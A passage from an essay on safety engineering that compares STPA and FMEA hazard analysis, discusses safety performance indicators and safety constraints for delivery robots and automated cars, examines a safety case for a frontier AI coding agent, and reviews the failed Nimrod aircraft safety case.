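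These figures allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found half of the hazards that STPA found. If the methods find hazards independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, FMEA should have found about half of all hazards. Counted on the same scale, it found 19, so the total would be about 38. The two methods together found 30, so both missed about eight. The number missed is probably higher, since some hazards are hard to find by any method.

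*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays. FMEA alone found eight hazards, which counts against the view, often held by analysts according to the paper, that STPA covers everything the reliability-based methods find and more.

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on a backup cooling system for spent fuel at a Finnish nuclear plant. STPA identified all 40 component failures and all four operator errors in the plant's existing risk model, and described the operator errors in more detail. Koivisto still saw little benefit for the extra time. But the system is simple and has no automatic control, so this was a weak test of STPA's main advantage. STPA also provided no way to rank its many scenarios, which is a serious drawback for an existing plant, where it isn't possible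 to fix everything.

Researchers sponsored by the American electricity industry's research institute compared six hazard analysis approaches, including STPA. According to a record from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, they concluded that none was sufficient on its own. Together, these results support using STPA alongside FMEA, especially for software and people's interactions with it. They don't show that STPA prevents more injuries, because all of these studies compared analyses on paper.

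STPA can lose sight of harm to people too. Analysts who write every scenario as the failure of a single part are in effect doing FMEA, a danger the handbook mentions. The loss can also be a proxy for that harm. Koivisto used the melting of nuclear fuel as the loss, which is sensible for a cooling system but leaves out a worker scalded while connecting a hose.

### Safety performance indicators

The robot company may be wrong about the street, so it has to keep checking its analysis after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, Safe Autonomy, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the safety case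 or the product.

Koopman calls a figure such as "the camera misses 1 per cent of people" a key performance indicator rather than an SPI, because it doesn't show whether 1 per cent is good enough. A score for smooth cornering is also a key performance indicator, unless the developer can connect it to safety. Requiring a threshold and a connection to safety directly counters the shift from specification to performance. A robotaxi company could turn the count of immobilised cars that it reports to California into an SPI by adding a threshold and a claim.

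For the delivery robots, the claim might be that they don't trap people in the road, and the threshold might be one failure to clear a ramp per 100,000 encounters. If the fleet has 200,000 encounters a month and exactly meets the threshold, it will average two failures a month. It would have six or more by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of months, so six failures in a month would be strong evidence that the claim is false, but three would not.

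Injuries are a lagging indicator, because they reveal a problem only after someone is hurt. A leading indicator, such as how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian (Koopman, 2021), gives earlier warning. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends checking the predictions of leading indicators against later lagging data, and adjusting the leading indicators accordingly. A developer that does this will notice when a leading indicator has stopped tracking harm.

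But a claim can be false while every SPI looks good. If a robot's camera doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair, the software won't record an encounter, let alone a failure. Ratiu and colleagues set out 11 such challenges, including warnings that arrive too late and safety cases too large to cover with indicators. They propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators themselves. One detects losses without any violation in the lower parts of the safety case. The robot company could do this by checking complaints from wheelchair users against its logs. The proposal is a starting point, which they don't test on a fleet.

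A company that sets its own thresholds for a safety performance indicator (SPI) can loosen them after a bad month, which makes the SPI another score to meet. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British scheme for monitoring automated vehicles, reduces this risk by making regulators responsible for the thresholds and giving manufacturers only a consultative role.

### Safety as a set of constraints

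Someone must decide which claims a system has to satisfy before SPIs can check them. Koopman and Widen define a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. A system is acceptably safe if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) contrasts satisfying many such constraints with optimising risk.

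Constraints can also be rules of behaviour. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car might be required to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is near, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. Developers can test that rule without estimating how many people a delayed fire engine would hurt.

Suppose the delivery robots replace vans that would have injured ten people a year, but one wheelchair user a year is hurt because a robot traps her in the road. By net risk alone, the robots are a clear improvement. With a constraint against blocking ramps, the company still has to fix the problem.

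Constraints can conflict. If a second constraint forbids robots to come within half a metre of a pedestrian, a robot on a crowded pavement may be unable to clear a ramp without violating it. Koopman and Widen's definition doesn't specify which constraint takes priority. The company could avoid this conflict by keeping its robots away from busy crossings, but withdrawing an ambulance or a medical system to satisfy a constraint could lead to deaths.

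Even constraints that don't conflict can increase total harm, as Koopman and Widen concede. Consider again the invented case where automated cars halve road deaths but double those of pedestrians, and add a more cautious design:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 65 |

A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise excludes design A. Choosing B instead saves 20 pedestrians and costs 35 other people their lives.

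Whether that is right depends on whether it matters who bears a risk. Pedestrians didn't choose the cars, and without a limit, a company could protect its customers at their expense. But some of the 35 would be riding in other people's cars and wouldn't have chosen the technology either. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes proponents who see a moral duty to release technology that saves lives, but he considers lower net harm only a starting point.

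Engineers can't settle this disagreement, but they can calculate how many extra deaths each constraint would lead to, and they should publish the figures. People who would accept 15 extra deaths a year to protect pedestrians might not accept 45. Without these figures, a company can turn its list of constraints into a checklist of rules it already meets. Koopman and Widen's definition implies that developers must identify everyone who might be affected, but in practice the company may choose whom to ask.

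### Safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers are now adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It counts frontier AI as safety-critical in deployments where a failure could kill someone or significantly damage property. Who might be hurt therefore depends on the use as well as the model, and a safety case for the model alone will leave much of that unknown.

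*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for one deployment, a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 at a company named RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing "unacceptable harm" over the next three months. The supporting argument treats harm through code that goes into products separately from harm by other routes. The parts worked out in detail give claims, the evidence needed to support them and "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

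This top claim has the advantage of being about harm rather than a test score. But it doesn't specify whom it protects, which depends on the definition of "unacceptable". If the definition covered only losses to RobotCorp, the case could succeed even though a faulty product injured a bystander. The definition would include the bystander if it covered anyone hurt by the company's products.

The evidence is harder to provide than the claim. To confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000 by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years. It therefore has to combine estimates for separate steps. In an invented calculation, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of writing a dangerous piece of code in three months, reviewers miss 1 in 20 of these, and tests miss 1 in 100:

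0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

That is within the limit, but only if the tests catch the flaws that reviewers miss as often as they catch others. If the tests miss half of the flaws that reviewers miss, the chance rises to 1 in 400, which is 25 times the limit. Even high benchmark scores for the agent can't replace evidence about how often tests and reviewers miss the same flaws. A safety case that relied on those scores would still be using the old proxies to support a claim about harm.

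The conclusion of the RobotCorp case is only that, once the specified controls are in place and the evidence meets its objectives, someone could argue that the agent is safe to deploy. Some branches of the argument go no further than claims and shares of the risk. The case is therefore evidence that researchers can write a harm-based argument for an AI system, but not yet that such an argument can succeed.

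### The Nimrod safety case

A finished safety case can be worse than an unfinished one. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

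Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became essentially a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230.

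A long flight record is weak evidence about an aircraft that has since been modified, because earlier flights reveal little about the dangers a change creates. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that changes to the Nimrod, including air-to-air refuelling equipment, had introduced new risks. Similarly, Waymo's early miles couldn't reveal a fault introduced by later software.

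The consultancy fees for the safety case came to more than £3 million. Human Factors 101 argues that the exercise gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. It also cites Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail crash and described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

The Nimrod is a single case, and Haddon-Cave judged its documents with hindsight about the fire, so his review can't show how often safety cases fail in this way. He believed that a good one would have saved the crew, so the review isn't an argument for abandoning safety cases. The fault he describes is that people started from the conclusion. The RobotCorp case avoids this because "not yet" is an allowed answer.

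Outside assessors can look for the same fault by asking what the developer changed because of the analysis. The robot company should be able to point to the new waiting place behind the kerb. Checking the safety argument alone won't show whether that change works, because an assessor who read only the documents could approve the delivery robot without seeing a wheelchair user try to get past it. UL 4600 concentrates on the quality of the safety argument. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman says of the standard's purpose, "We're not standardizing the product".
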